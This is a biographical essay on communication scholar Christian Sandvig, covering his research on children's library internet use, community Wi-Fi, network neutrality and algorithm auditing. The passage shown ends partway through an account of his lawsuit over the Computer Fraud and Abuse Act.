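# Christian Sandvig: a career from communication research at Stanford to the Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing at Michigan

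## Stanford and Oxford: training in communication and internet policy, to 2002

Christian Sandvig is a communication scholar and former programmer at the University of Michigan, where he holds the H. Marshall McLuhan Collegiate Professorship and directs the Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing. He studies what happens when software, rather than an editor or a librarian, selects and orders the information people see. Outside his field, he is known mostly for algorithm auditing, the testing of such software from the outside for harmful or unlawful behavior, and for a lawsuit against the US Attorney General over the right to do it. On his university home page, *Christian Sandvig*, he gives the lawsuit more space than anything else he has done. Both the auditing and the lawsuit date from his years at Michigan, and he came to them through an older subject, the regulation of telephone lines,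 radio frequencies and internet access.

Communication as a field in American universities grew largely out of speech and journalism. Some of its scholars run experiments on how messages persuade, and others study newsrooms or audiences. A smaller number study who owns and regulates the channels of communication, and who lacks access to them. Their work overlaps with telecommunications policy, the rules on who may run communication networks, on what terms, and who gets access to them.

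For most of the twentieth century, the United States had separate rules for separate media. A radio station needed a license but chose its own programs. A telephone company worked under common carriage, the duty to serve all customers without unfair discrimination, so it had to connect anyone who paid the published rate and had no say over the conversation. The internet upset this arrangement because one wire could carry voice, video and text. In *Communications Policy in Transition*, a collection of research on the problem, Compaine and Greenstein (2001) describe how the Telecommunications Act of 1996 left regulators and courts to apply loose standards such as "fair" and "reasonable", which led to nonstop litigation. A typical dispute was over whether a cable company that sold internet access over a line built for television had to let rival providers use the line, as a telephone company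 would. In March 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, put cable internet service in a category outside common carriage.

Sandvig was already interested in communication and internet policy as an undergraduate at the University of California, Davis, where he received a bachelor's degree in rhetoric and communication in March 1997. *Curriculum Vita* (Sandvig, 2017), the fullest record of these years, lists two student conference papers on the internet, one about its break with traditional publishing and one about *Wired* magazine's idea of the "netizen". He also chaired a committee on content policy for the Davis Community Network, which gave him some practical experience writing rules for network users.

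He then went to Stanford, and worked as a programmer through much of his graduate training. He worked from 1997 to 2000 for ARAMARK, a food and facilities services company in Philadelphia, and from 2000 to 2001 for Digital Integrity, a software firm in San Mateo. He received a master's degree in political communication in December 1999. He also wrote with Steven Chaffee, a senior scholar of media and politics, and three others about the attention voters paid to messages that contradicted their own views during the 1998 election campaign.

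Sandvig moved to policy during his doctorate, which he earned in January 2002 with the dissertation *Computer Networks, Real and Imagined*. It examined rival ideas of communication in how people design, discuss, use and regulate networks. According to *Dr Christian Sandvig*, a biographical page from his time at the Oxford Internet Institute, he studied ideas about what computer networks are good for in the development of networking technology at four sites, including a computer center for young children in inner-city San Francisco. His committee included Theodore Glasser, who worked on journalism and the press, Robert McGinn, who worked on the ethics of technology, and Byron Reeves, who worked on the psychology of how people respond to media.

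Sandvig's adviser, François Bar, studied the economics and regulation of networks. In 2000, Bar and five co-authors published an article on internet access policy in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. That September, he and Sandvig presented "Rules From Truth", a paper on how access policy should work after the old divisions between media had collapsed. They returned to the question in "US Communications Policy After Convergence", published in *Media, Culture & Society* in 2008 and translated in a Brazilian law journal the next year.

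### Children at the library's terminals

The San Francisco site came from a project that began before Sandvig reached Stanford. In 1996 the National Science Foundation (NSF) granted $254,438 for the San Francisco Electronic Library Project. Sandvig worked on its research and evaluation team. Murase, Boutilier and Sandvig (1999) published the first account in *Strategies for Promoting Access to the Internet Among Children and Youth*. Emily Murase was also at Stanford, and Sybil Boutilier worked for the San Francisco Public Library.

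The centerpiece was the Electronic Discovery Center, an island of 12 computers in the children's section of the main library. The computers had a fast internet connection and educational software on CD-ROM. The library reserved them, in 30-minute slots, for children and adults accompanying a child. About 100 children a day used the center in a typical week, and the computers were rarely free.

For six weeks in the spring of 1998, one member of the team, whom Murase and colleagues do not name, watched the children without taking part and informally interviewed them and the volunteers who helped them. The children seldom did schoolwork. They mostly used the internet to play arcade-style games. Live chat was the second most common use, and MUDs and MOOs, which are shared worlds that players explore by typing, were third. Only the youngest children used the educational software much.

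The children also did all this together. Two would split a keyboard between them ("You use this part of the keyboard, and I'll use this part"), or one would use the mouse and the other the keyboard. Children whose half hour was up stayed to coach the next child, and the advice was usually welcome, even from strangers. Some of the benefit reached older relatives. Volunteers noticed that children often knew more about computers than their parents did, and the observer saw an immigrant grandmother and a toddler learning to read English from the same CD-ROM.

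The librarians had a harder time. They complained of noise and a "video game arcade" atmosphere. Because they sat nearest to the machines, they ended up repairing them, often without having had a comparable computer of their own to learn on. At one branch, neither the patron nor the librarian knew how to type a web address into a browser.

This evidence is vivid but limited. It comes from one observer in one room, it ranks the uses without giving counts, and the people who ran the project also evaluated it. It supports the finding about play better than the finding about learning, because an observer can see that a child is playing a game, but nobody tested what the children who coached one another had learned. The team's other evaluations also had weaknesses. In May 1998 the team ran an online "Civic Conference" in which students at three high schools questioned officials, including the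 chief of police. The 44 participants it surveyed paid more attention to news on the topics and were less cynical about local government than 31 students from comparable classes, but the groups were too small for the differences to reach statistical significance. Only one of the teachers had properly built the exercise into the course.

Sandvig wrote his own papers about the children's center. A paper on play in the children's library was among the top four student papers in its division at the International Communication Association in June 2000. That September, a longer treatment, "The Internet disconnect in children's policy", won first prize for student papers at the Telecommunications Policy Research Conference, an annual scholarly meeting on communication regulation. It became a chapter in Compaine and Greenstein's collection. Two journal articles followed, *Public Internet Access for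 Young Children in the Inner City* (Sandvig, 2003) and *The Internet at Play* (Sandvig, 2006). The 2003 article's subtitle is "Access Subsidy and Content Regulation", after the policies at stake.

Murase and colleagues put the 1996 Act's subsidy for connecting schools and libraries at an estimated $620 million a year. Their project ended before the money began to flow, so it offered an early look at what the subsidy would buy. Supporters had promised better education, communication and citizenship. The library's terminals were full but rarely used for homework, which fit poorly with the promise of better education if that meant homework. One could respond by steering the use, as the Civic Conference did, though this required committed teachers, or by taking a broader view of the benefit that included the shared keyboards and the grandmother. Murase and colleagues leaned toward the broader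 view, but they listed the missing link to the school curriculum among the center's problems.

Later evidence from schools supports the point about homework. The subsidy program, known as E-Rate, narrowed the gap in internet access between richer and poorer schools but had no immediate effect on measured student outcomes, according to Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*. This evidence comes from schools rather than libraries, and test results would miss most of what the observer in San Francisco found valuable. Still, access and achievement were separate, and the argument for subsidy had often conflated them. Johnson, however, in *Internet Use and Child Development*, cites Sandvig's 2003 article for the view that children without internet access are socially and educationally disadvantaged, which is closer to the case for the subsidy.

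Three months after Sandvig collected his prize, President Clinton signed the Children's Internet Protection Act. Jaeger, a scholar of information policy, explains that the law requires public schools and libraries that take certain federal funds to install filters against harmful images, and that the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 2003. Subsidized internet access therefore came with filters. But the filters dealt with images, while the children in San Francisco spent their time on games and typed conversation, which carry different risks, such as meeting a stranger in a chat room. The law assumed that children went online to look things up, so it was poorly suited to children who went online to play.

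In the same month as the prize, Sandvig and Murase presented a paper on the methods and ethics of observing network data without disturbing the users.

### Radio in 1927 and the internet's core

Two other early essays dealt with the network itself and who controls it. Sandvig presented "Welcome to 1927" in Seattle in May 2000, after a first attempt at the theme in 1998, and published it in a book in 2004. It compares policy on domain names, the readable addresses of websites, with how the United States allocated radio frequencies, and treats both as cases of creating property rights.

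On the radio side of the comparison, a federal court held in 1926 that the Commerce Department could not stop a station from changing its frequency, and stations began to interfere with one another's broadcasts. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A license allowed a station to use a frequency but not to own it. In practice, the commission's reassignments favored large commercial broadcasters, and many university and other nonprofit stations stopped broadcasting.

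In 1998 the US government began to hand management of domain names to a new private nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The next year ICANN adopted a procedure that let trademark owners take a name from someone who had registered it in bad faith. Sandvig disapproved of the result, judging by the title of an article he wrote in the summer of 2000 for the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group: "Understanding a Domain Name Policy Gone Wrong".

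The analogy between radio frequencies and domain names is imperfect. Two stations on the same frequency physically interfere with each other, whereas domain names are scarce only because people want the same few memorable ones, and an administrator can always add new endings alongside ".com". The analogy works better as political history, because in both cases a small body decided who got what before most of the public had any stake in it, and early holders then had an interest in defending what they held.

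The second essay, "The End-to-End Network that Isn't", takes its name from an idea in computer science. In 1984 Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. Every link along the route can check for errors, but the file may still be damaged on a disk at either end. The receiving program therefore has to check the whole file anyway, and the checks along the way can only save time. The three concluded that designers should usually put such functions at the ends and keep the middle simple. By 2000 legal scholars, including Lawrence Lessig and Mark Lemley, had drawn a policy from this advice. They argued that anyone can launch a new service without the network owner's permission because the core of the internet passes all traffic along in the same way, and that the law should keep it so.

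Sandvig questioned whether the internet was such a network, and whether an argument from computer science could be applied to regulation. There were grounds for both doubts. By 2001 operators had filled the network with firewalls that block traffic, caches that store popular pages closer to some users than to others, and devices that hide many computers behind one address. The 1984 argument is about correctness and efficiency, not about who ought to hold power over a network, which a regulator has to decide. Defenders of the principle could answer that it describes a goal, and that every departure from it is a reason for a rule. That exchange soon became part of the debate over network neutrality, which Sandvig took up at Illinois.

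### Oxford

Sandvig went to England before receiving his doctorate. In 2001–2002 he was an Information Policy Fellow of the Markle Foundation, a New York philanthropy, in the Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy at Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies. Scholars there study law by looking at how people live with it, an approach that suited his research on internet policy in a San Francisco children's library. He taught a seminar on internet law and policy. In March 2002 he chaired the program of the center's conference on law and anthropology, which focused on grounding internet regulation in lived experience, and presented his library research there. He also lectured to media lawyers from south-eastern Europe and the Caucasus, and advised a European Commission project on codes of conduct for internet companies and other self-regulating bodies.

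He continued this work after the fellowship with a series of seminars, from 2002 to 2004, on bringing academic research into internet policymaking, for which Britain's Economic and Social Research Council gave him £12,532. He also spent short periods in the summers of 2002 and 2003 at the new Oxford Internet Institute, where he studied the use of improvised Wi-Fi networks to deliver internet service.

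In 2002 Rutgers University, Columbia University and the American Association for the Advancement of Science named Sandvig a "Next Generation Leader in Science & Technology Policy" in a competition for junior faculty. The NSF funded the competition, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. His entry proposed rethinking end-to-end arguments in internet regulation. He prepared the paper for the winners' symposium in Washington that November. By then he was an assistant professor of speech communication at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

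## Illinois: wireless networks, rural internet use and Microsoft Research, 2002–2012

Sandvig stayed at Illinois for ten years. When he became an associate professor in 2008, he also took posts in media and cinema studies, the Institute of Communications Research and the Coordinated Science Laboratory, which is part of the College of Engineering. One of his courses taught programming to freshmen in media-related majors who had never programmed. In 2011 he founded the Center for People and Infrastructures, which he co-directed until he left for Michigan the next year. According to his 2017 CV, the university gave him its campus-wide award for public engagement in 2012 for connecting research to societal problems.

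The center's name refers to infrastructure studies, which is research on how people build and govern the technical systems that everyday life depends on, and whom those systems serve. Historians of technology and sociologists of science did much of the early work. The historian Thomas Hughes showed in the 1980s that electric power spread through deals with cities, financiers and regulators as well as through better generators. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star observed that people mostly notice infrastructure when it breaks, and that what helps one person can obstruct another, as stairs obstruct someone in a wheelchair. Researchers in this tradition therefore often study dull things like technical standards, factory settings and maintenance.

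### Amateurs with antennas

At Illinois, Sandvig moved from studying library users, who relied on a network someone else provided, to studying people who built their own. Wi-Fi was new and cheap, and it ran on radio frequencies that anyone could use without a license. Enthusiasts in many cities put antennas on roofs and shared their connections with neighbors, and some predicted they would replace the telephone company.

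In *Disorderly Infrastructure*, a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute in his first semester at Illinois, Sandvig (2002) asked how a Wi-Fi network comes to exist and compared Wi-Fi with the rural telephone cooperative. The NSF then gave him $121,965 to study the question from 2003 to 2005. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, farmers once built their own telephone systems, "although not very good ones", and the project would examine whether a decentralized network could be a viable alternative to a centrally developed one. He planned to measure the spread of Wi-Fi in two neighborhoods of different social and economic status.

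Sandvig's main publication on the subject, *An initial assessment of cooperative action in Wi-Fi networking* (2004), examined three activities of Wi-Fi groups. They mapped wireless networks, sometimes by "warchalking", or chalking symbols on walls or pavements to mark a nearby connection. They wrote open-source portal software, which manages users as they log on to a shared network. They also provided service as an alternative to a commercial subscription. Sandvig found that the groups existed mainly to build expertise among people who were already skilled, though he thought those skills might be directed toward social goals.

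This finding undercut the hope that amateurs would connect people whom companies had passed over. *Anytime?*, an article on municipal wireless networks that cites Sandvig's study, reports that many members came from the free software movement, which fits his finding, but also that some became interested because they couldn't get high-speed internet at home. Sandvig himself sat on the policy advisory board of the Champaign-Urbana Community Wireless Network from 2003 to 2010, and wrote a conference paper in 2004 with Sascha Meinrath, one of its founders. That gave him good access and some stake in the outcome, though his conclusion was not flattering to the movement.

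In 2006 he won a Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award, the NSF's main grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. The $406,090 award ran until 2011 and funded "Predicting the Development of Decentralized Communication Systems", a project on how networks grow without a central planner. In 2007 he presented a method for predicting where people would deploy unlicensed radio devices, and a paper with E. Lyon on how Wi-Fi networks cluster.

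Sandvig's RED Project, an interactive system from 2007, used redlining as a visual metaphor for unequal access to technology, according to the University of Michigan's *Projects* page for his lab. Redlining was the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods, often Black ones.

### Factory settings as regulation

Sandvig worked with Rajiv Shah, who studied how software regulates behavior, to find out how many people changed the factory settings on their wireless routers. These settings included the network name, the password and whether traffic was encrypted. In the mid-2000s many routers came with encryption off, so a neighbor could use the connection or read what passed over it. Newspapers and instruction manuals told people to change the settings.

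Shah and Sandvig used records of about 400,000 routers, collected over four years, from the online database WifiMaps.com. They also surveyed 1,996 routers themselves in parts of three Chicago census tracts, which they chose for contrast in education and income. They listed the known factory settings for particular brands and models, identified each router's manufacturer from information the router broadcast, and checked whether its settings still matched the list.

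Only half of the owners of the most popular brand had changed any settings. Between 96 and 99 percent of users kept the defaults that manufacturers set, but 28 to 57 percent changed a default when experts urged them to. People in poorer and less educated areas seemed less likely to change their settings, but the data on that point were inconclusive.

Shah and Sandvig published the study in 2008 as "Defaults as De Facto Regulation". Legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig had already argued that software can regulate people as effectively as law does, but there was little measurement to support the claim until then. The study provided some. Its lesson for policy was that lawmakers who leave security or privacy to "individual choice" in practice let the manufacturer decide for most people.

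Some people whose routers arrived with encryption on may have wanted it and would have turned it on themselves, so keeping a setting isn't always the same as obeying it. But this can't explain much of the gap, because a much smaller share of people turned on protection themselves than kept it when it came switched on. The method was also limited because a survey from the street can detect a network's name and whether it uses encryption, but not the administrator's password, and because the records on WifiMaps.com were not a random sample of homes.

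Many people still keep their router's default settings. *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025) reports a survey of 3,242 broadband users in which 47 percent had never changed the factory settings and 81 percent still had the original administrator password. Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to give each one its own password or make the owner set one, and Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024.

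### Rural and urban friends

The best-known study of Sandvig's Illinois years, "The Network in the Garden", compared rural and urban Americans on MySpace, then the most popular social network in the United States. Sandvig wrote it with two members of the computer science department, doctoral student Eric Gilbert and Karrie Karahalios, a professor who designed ways to visualize social life online.

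They collected the profiles of more than 3,000 users, along with about 340,000 friendships and 200,000 messages. They based their predictions on research into social capital, the benefits people get from knowing and trusting one another. Rural people tend to rely on a small circle of family and neighbors, while people in cities have more acquaintances but know them less well. If people carried these habits online, rural users would have fewer friends on the site, and those friends would live closer to them.

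As predicted, rural users listed far fewer friends, and those friends lived much closer to home. The two groups also differed in their balance of men and women and in how they used privacy settings. Gilbert, Karahalios and Sandvig suggested that designers reconsider the choice between "friend" and "not a friend", which suits people who add acquaintances freely, and let trust build in stages.

The paper won a best paper award in 2008 at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers. Its data cover one site at one time and don't show why the groups differed. Rural users may have preferred a small circle, or fewer of the people they knew may have been online, since fast connections were scarcer in the countryside. The design advice depends on the first explanation. If the second is right, better rural internet service would narrow the gap without any change to the site. Sandvig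 later wrote about rural people online in a *Huffington Post* piece titled "Are Rural People Meaner?".

### Internet service on Native American land

Sandvig did fieldwork in southern California on the difficulty of getting internet service at all. His chapter "Connection at Ewiiaapaayp Mountain" is about the Tribal Digital Village, a wireless network that an association of tribes in the region began building in 2001. It appeared in 2012 in Nakamura and Chow-White's *Race After the Internet*, a collection on how digital media shape ideas about race. The Ewiiaapaayp are a small band of Kumeyaay people whose reservation lies in the mountains east of San Diego.

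Telephone and cable companies had little reason to run lines to small settlements in steep country. The tribes put radio relays, some of them solar-powered, on high ground and passed the signal from one reservation to the next. They had a $5 million grant from Hewlett-Packard and technical help from the University of California, San Diego, where engineers were testing long-distance wireless links with NSF money.

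The tribes built their network because nobody else would, unlike the urban Wi-Fi enthusiasts of the 2004 study, who built theirs largely because they enjoyed it and learned from it. In a 2009 conference paper, Sandvig called people in the tribes' position "reluctant producers" of infrastructure. He described their work as "appropriation toward parity", meaning that they used unusual technology in unusual ways to get the ordinary internet service that people elsewhere bought from a company.

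Duarte (2013), in a dissertation on broadband in Indian Country, has a different emphasis. She argues that for tribal leaders, reliable and affordable internet service is a matter of self-determination, because a tribe that controls its own network is better able to govern itself and look after its land and people. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a tribe can want both ordinary service and control over it, but they would lead to different policies. A subsidy to a telephone company might be enough to achieve parity, whereas self-determination requires that the tribe own the network.

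The case also bears on the question in Sandvig's first NSF grant. A decentralized network could clearly work, even in terrain where the commercial carriers had failed. But this one needed a large corporation's money and a research university's engineers, so the case is weak evidence that local groups can do without central institutions.

### Network neutrality

While studying people who built networks, Sandvig returned to the rules for companies that owned them. Network neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike. The law professor Tim Wu coined the term in 2003. Kimball (2018) traces the idea partly to common carriage and partly to the end-to-end argument about network design, which Sandvig had questioned in his earlier essay.

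*Network neutrality is the new common carriage* (Sandvig, 2007) reviewed documented cases in which internet providers treated some traffic or customers differently from others. Sandvig found that providers discriminated in many more ways than the public debate covered, often in secret. That debate focused on a few kinds of discrimination against content, such as slowing down a competitor's video. It also took place mostly among lawyers, although the discrimination was often built into the technology and couldn't be found by reading a statute or contract.

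Sandvig then asked whether one general rule could deal with all this. Some discrimination is useful. Most customers are glad when a provider blocks a common route for spam, even though this treats one kind of traffic worse than another. A ban on all unequal treatment would prohibit this too, while a ban on a short list of abuses would miss any others. Sandvig compared the problem with older disputes over common carriage, which were also about which differences in treatment were acceptable. The issue was therefore less novel than people supposed, and a single rule was unlikely to resolve it.

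He concluded that policymakers needed an account of the network's role in society, so that they could judge whether a particular kind of discrimination was good or bad. They also needed providers to disclose much more about what they did inside their networks.

Sandvig's argument about secrecy soon gained support. In October 2007 the Associated Press reported tests showing that Comcast, the largest cable company in the United States, was secretly interrupting its customers' file-sharing.

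The most serious objection is to the title's comparison of network neutrality with common carriage. Reid (2024) reviews the history of common carriage in telecommunications law since the Civil War and argues that it isn't a coherent field. Its meaning has varied with technology and circumstances, and courts have treated it differently. Reid argues that invoking it distracts lawmakers and judges from the hard question of when the government should intervene. In *Common Carriage's Domain*, Yoo likewise criticizes neutrality advocates who adopt common carriage as a legal basis while overlooking its history and critics. The two also differ in substance. A telephone company had to charge similar customers the same price for the same service but could usually charge more for a better one, whereas many neutrality proposals would forbid an internet provider to sell faster delivery to a website.

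The objection weakens Sandvig's title more than his conclusion. If common carriage has no settled meaning, calling neutrality the new version of it explains little. But Reid wants lawmakers to face the normative question directly, and so did Sandvig. Sandvig's article lacks a rule that a company or a court could apply right away. Supporters of firm rules reasonably point out that judging each practice takes time, and a small website that a provider has slowed down may not survive the wait.

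The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, and a court struck down most of them in 2014. The FCC adopted stronger rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, but an appeals court threw out the restored rules in January 2025. A duty to disclose network practices, which dates from 2010, survived in some form throughout, so disclosure proved more durable than the general neutrality rule. But the courts objected mainly that the FCC lacked the legal authority for its rules, which doesn't show that the rules were unworkable.

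### Policy work from below

Sandvig took part in some of these proceedings. In 2003 he wrote a position paper for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in favor of more unlicensed spectrum. The title of its Spanish translation adds the condition that regulators keep public-interest review and dedicated uses. In 2004 he filed comments with the FCC, which was considering whether to allow unlicensed devices between 3650 and 3700 megahertz. The commission adopted a compromise the next year that let anyone get a license but required licensees to register transmitters and share the band.

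He also spoke to Thailand's telecommunications regulator in 2007, testified to a Singapore government committee on new media in 2008, and joined the State of Illinois Broadband Deployment Council in 2012. *Short Curriculum Vita* (Sandvig, 2024) lists more governments, but it groups together those that cited him, heard his testimony and consulted him, so it shows little about his influence on any of them.

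Sandvig's research suggested that much of telecommunications policy was worked out locally. A 2011 article in the *Federal Communications Law Journal* followed two local cases from 2003 to 2005. In one, an entrepreneur's wireless project in a small city never started because the frequencies never looked empty enough. In the other, two wireless internet companies fought a "war" that recalled radio before regulation, the period he had written about in his essay on 1927. Sandvig called this approach "telecommunications policy from below". The FCC had opened the frequencies to everyone, and the people using them had to work out what that meant.

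### Visiting posts and Microsoft Research

From 2008 Sandvig spent much of his time away from Illinois. That year he was a visiting associate professor with the People and Practices Research Group at Intel in Portland, Oregon, where social scientists studied how people lived with technology. Intel also gave $25,000 for his research. He wrote a 2010 conference paper, "Strange Infrastructures", with Shinjoung Yeo and Dawn Nafus, an anthropologist at Intel.

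Sandvig was a visiting scholar at McGill University in Montreal in 2009. In 2009–10 he was a visiting scholar at MIT's Sloan School of Management and a resident fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. He stayed at Berkman as a faculty associate until 2015. Online video was taking over the internet at the time of his fellowship, and his lectures at Berkman and MIT were often about television, including one called "The Television Can Not Be Revolutionized". He developed the theme in a 2015 book chapter on distribution infrastructure, "The Internet as the Anti-Television".

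Sandvig's 2017 CV lists him as a consulting researcher at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2010, with no end date. His short 2024 CV gives only the year 2010. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists Microsoft among his visiting appointments. All three sources describe an outside association, and none lists him as permanent staff.

The Social Media Collective was a group of social scientists and humanities scholars at the Cambridge laboratory. Over the years its members included danah boyd, Nancy Baym, Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie, as well as postdoctoral researchers, interns and academic visitors. They published in academic journals and kept a shared blog, where Sandvig wrote at length for a general audience. His subjects included Facebook's news feed, recommendation systems and, later, his lawsuit.

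Sandvig's June 2014 post "Corrupt Personalization" began with a question from his undergraduates about the worst that algorithms might do. Scholars usually answered that personalized media are bad for democracy. Sandvig thought this answer lacked urgency, because getting exactly what one wants sounds rather pleasant. He warned instead that a system might draw people's attention to interests that are not their own while appearing to serve them. One of his examples was Facebook's reuse of an old "like" for a company to promote new material that the user had never seen. He conceded that it is hard to say what a person's authentic interests are. Without some answer, one can't tell corrupt personalization from the ordinary kind. The Facebook example avoids this difficulty because the user hadn't endorsed the new material at all.

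The blog was still publishing work related to Sandvig's in 2020, when the Social Media Collective's *Race, Policing, and Computing* introduced his Michigan center's study of Detroit's police cameras.

### Karahalios, Hamilton and Langbort

Three colleagues from Illinois became Sandvig's long-term collaborators. He had worked with Karahalios since the MySpace study. Kevin Hamilton was an artist who taught new media and wrote about the history of technology. Cedric Langbort was an aerospace engineer who worked on control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems such as aircraft and power grids. Together they could build software, analyze it, and study how its users saw it.

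Their research was shifting from wires and radio waves to the software that ran over them. Sandvig shared in three grants that began in 2012, worth a total of about $500,000. They funded an educational game about the power grid, an "interface" between people and infrastructure, and a theory of how people and algorithms make decisions. He left for Michigan that year but remained associate faculty at the Center for People and Infrastructures. In May 2013 the four presented "Re-Centering the Algorithm" at New York University, and a year later they presented the paper that proposed auditing algorithms for discrimination.

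## Michigan: algorithm audits and the lawsuit over research accounts, 2012–2022

Sandvig moved to the University of Michigan in 2012 as an associate professor in Communication Studies and the School of Information, which studies how people and organizations create, organize and use information. He became a full professor in 2016 and received the McLuhan chair, named after the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, in 2018. He also has an appointment in the Center for Political Studies at the university's Institute for Social Research.

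Much of Sandvig's work at Michigan was about research methods. In 2015 he and Eszter Hargittai, who studies how people use the internet, edited *Digital Research Confidential*, a book in which researchers describe what really happened during their studies of online behavior. In his own research, he worked on how to study software that its owner keeps secret.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

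The paper that Sandvig presented with his three Illinois collaborators in May 2014 opens with the case of SABRE, a computer system run by American Airlines that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, and the company began to rank its own flights higher, even when they were longer and more expensive. Its president told Congress that the company had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

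No such rule covered search engines or social media. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) asked how outsiders could still examine them, and borrowed a method from research on discrimination, the audit study. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common version for jobs, researchers send employers equally good résumés and vary only the name, using "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others. If Lakisha gets fewer replies, the name is the likely reason. Researchers can also send actors in person, but two people always differ in more than race, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

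These studies break some ordinary rules of research by deceiving people, wasting the time of honest employers and not asking for consent. Scholars accept this because the evidence is important and hard to get any other way. They are less forgiving when the question is trivial. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning. His dean condemned the project, and two dozen restaurant owners sued.

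Moving the method online changed its target. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, while a study of web search in a country where Google has nearly the whole market examines a single company. Sandvig and his colleagues therefore expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting, and expected companies to fight them.

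They also wanted to find harm that broke no law. In 2012 some women on YouTube marked videos with revealing thumbnails as "responses" to popular news clips, so that the site would recommend them to people who had watched the news. A pattern of such recommendations might drive viewers away from politics, but it takes many tests to detect one.

The paper describes five audit designs. In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm's code, but companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reading the code also may not help much, because what a large system does depends on the data it receives. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did.

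In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what they see on a site, or ask them to share their searches and results. This doesn't disturb the site, but people misremember and may not want to discuss their health or income. The researcher also controls nothing, so if poorer users get worse results, the cause could be their income, their location or what they searched for.

In a scraping audit, the researcher writes a program that sends a site many requests and saves the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 narrow film genres on Netflix. Scraping has the same difficulty with cause and effect, and it also carries legal risk. Websites' terms of service often forbid automated data collection, and breaking them might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. A lawyer had advised one of the four that scraping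 was almost certainly illegal under the act.

The sock puppet audit is closest to the original housing tests, but it uses computer programs instead of actors. Sandvig and Karahalios later planned one for real estate websites, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018). They would write bots that browse the web as a person might, each with several false identities. The bots would behave online in ways associated with a particular race, so that any company tracking them would draw conclusions from that behavior. They would then search for homes, and the program would record every property they were shown. If bots with different habits were shown different homes, the sites or their advertisers were responding to those habits.

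Such a result would show that the treatment differed, but not that anyone intended the difference. Browsing habits also reflect income and age, so the researchers would need to choose carefully which habits to simulate. The false users might also distort the system under study, and the legal risk is at least as great as with scraping.

In a crowdsourced audit, real people do the testing, for pay or as volunteers. A researcher might pay people in many countries to run the same searches and send in the results, which would vary the location without deceiving anyone. This method can be expensive, and volunteers who pretend to be someone else still put false information into the system. Sandvig and colleagues still considered it the most promising design, mainly because the law seemed to let people do things that it prohibited programs from doing. They thought this distinction was absurd and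 called for exceptions to the CFAA and for professional guidelines that would sometimes allow researchers to break a site's terms.

Sandvig's lab says on its University of Michigan page that it coined the phrase "algorithm auditing". The practice is older than the 2014 paper. *List of Algorithm Audits*, a catalog of published work, includes a 2012 study that used sock puppets to look for price discrimination and a 2013 study that used a crowd. Also in 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google ads were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones, according to Penn HCI's *AI Auditing*, the slides for a 2026 university class. The lab has a more plausible claim to the phrase than to the practice, because the 2014 paper presents "algorithm audits" as a new proposal, though someone may have used the phrase earlier.

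The Penn HCI class still teaches the paper's classification of five designs, and *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the research, cites the paper for its survey of methods. Metaxa, Park and colleagues, including Sandvig and Karahalios, reused the title *Auditing Algorithms* for a longer treatment in 2021.

### What Facebook users knew

A study published in 2015, the year after the audit paper, examined whether Facebook users knew that a curation algorithm decided which posts appeared in their news feeds and in what order. Motahhare Eslami, a doctoral student at Illinois, led the study with Karahalios, Hamilton, Sandvig and four others. Its title, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]", comes from a participant's remark.

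The team interviewed 40 Facebook users about how they thought the feed worked. It then showed them FeedVis, a program it had built to display everything their friends had posted beside the selection Facebook had shown them. Twenty-five of the 40 hadn't known that Facebook filtered the feed.

Many of these people were surprised and angry at first, especially when the missing posts came from family or close friends. Some had noticed a friend's silence before and assumed that the friend had chosen to leave them out. By the end of the session, most participants were satisfied with what Facebook chose for them. When the team contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the site as before the study, but reported using it more actively and feeling more in control.

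The 40 participants were not a random sample, so the study can't show what share of all Facebook users were unaware. But the finding about friendship doesn't depend on the exact share. It shows a harm that an audit of the software alone would miss, because the harm comes from what people believe about one another when they don't know a program has intervened.

The NSF supported related research with a grant of $1,199,225 from 2016 to 2019. In May 2016 the Obama White House recommended research on "algorithmic auditing and external testing of big data systems" in *Big Data*, a report on algorithms and civil rights. On its web page, the University of Michigan lab describes this as one of five research strategies essential to the future of technology in the United States. That is generous, because the report was about fairness in the use of data, and at least one of its five recommendations,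 broadening participation in computer science, wasn't about research.

### Suing the Attorney General

The following month Sandvig went to court over the CFAA, the law that the 2014 paper had criticized. The act, which dates from the 1980s, before websites existed, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A basic first offense carries up to a year in prison. If a website's terms determine who is authorized, anyone who breaks them may be committing a crime.

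Prosecutors had tried this theory when they charged Lori Drew, who had used a false MySpace account to bully a teenage girl. The jury acquitted her of a felony but convicted her of a misdemeanor for breaking MySpace's terms. In 2009 a judge threw out the conviction because that reading made the law too vague.

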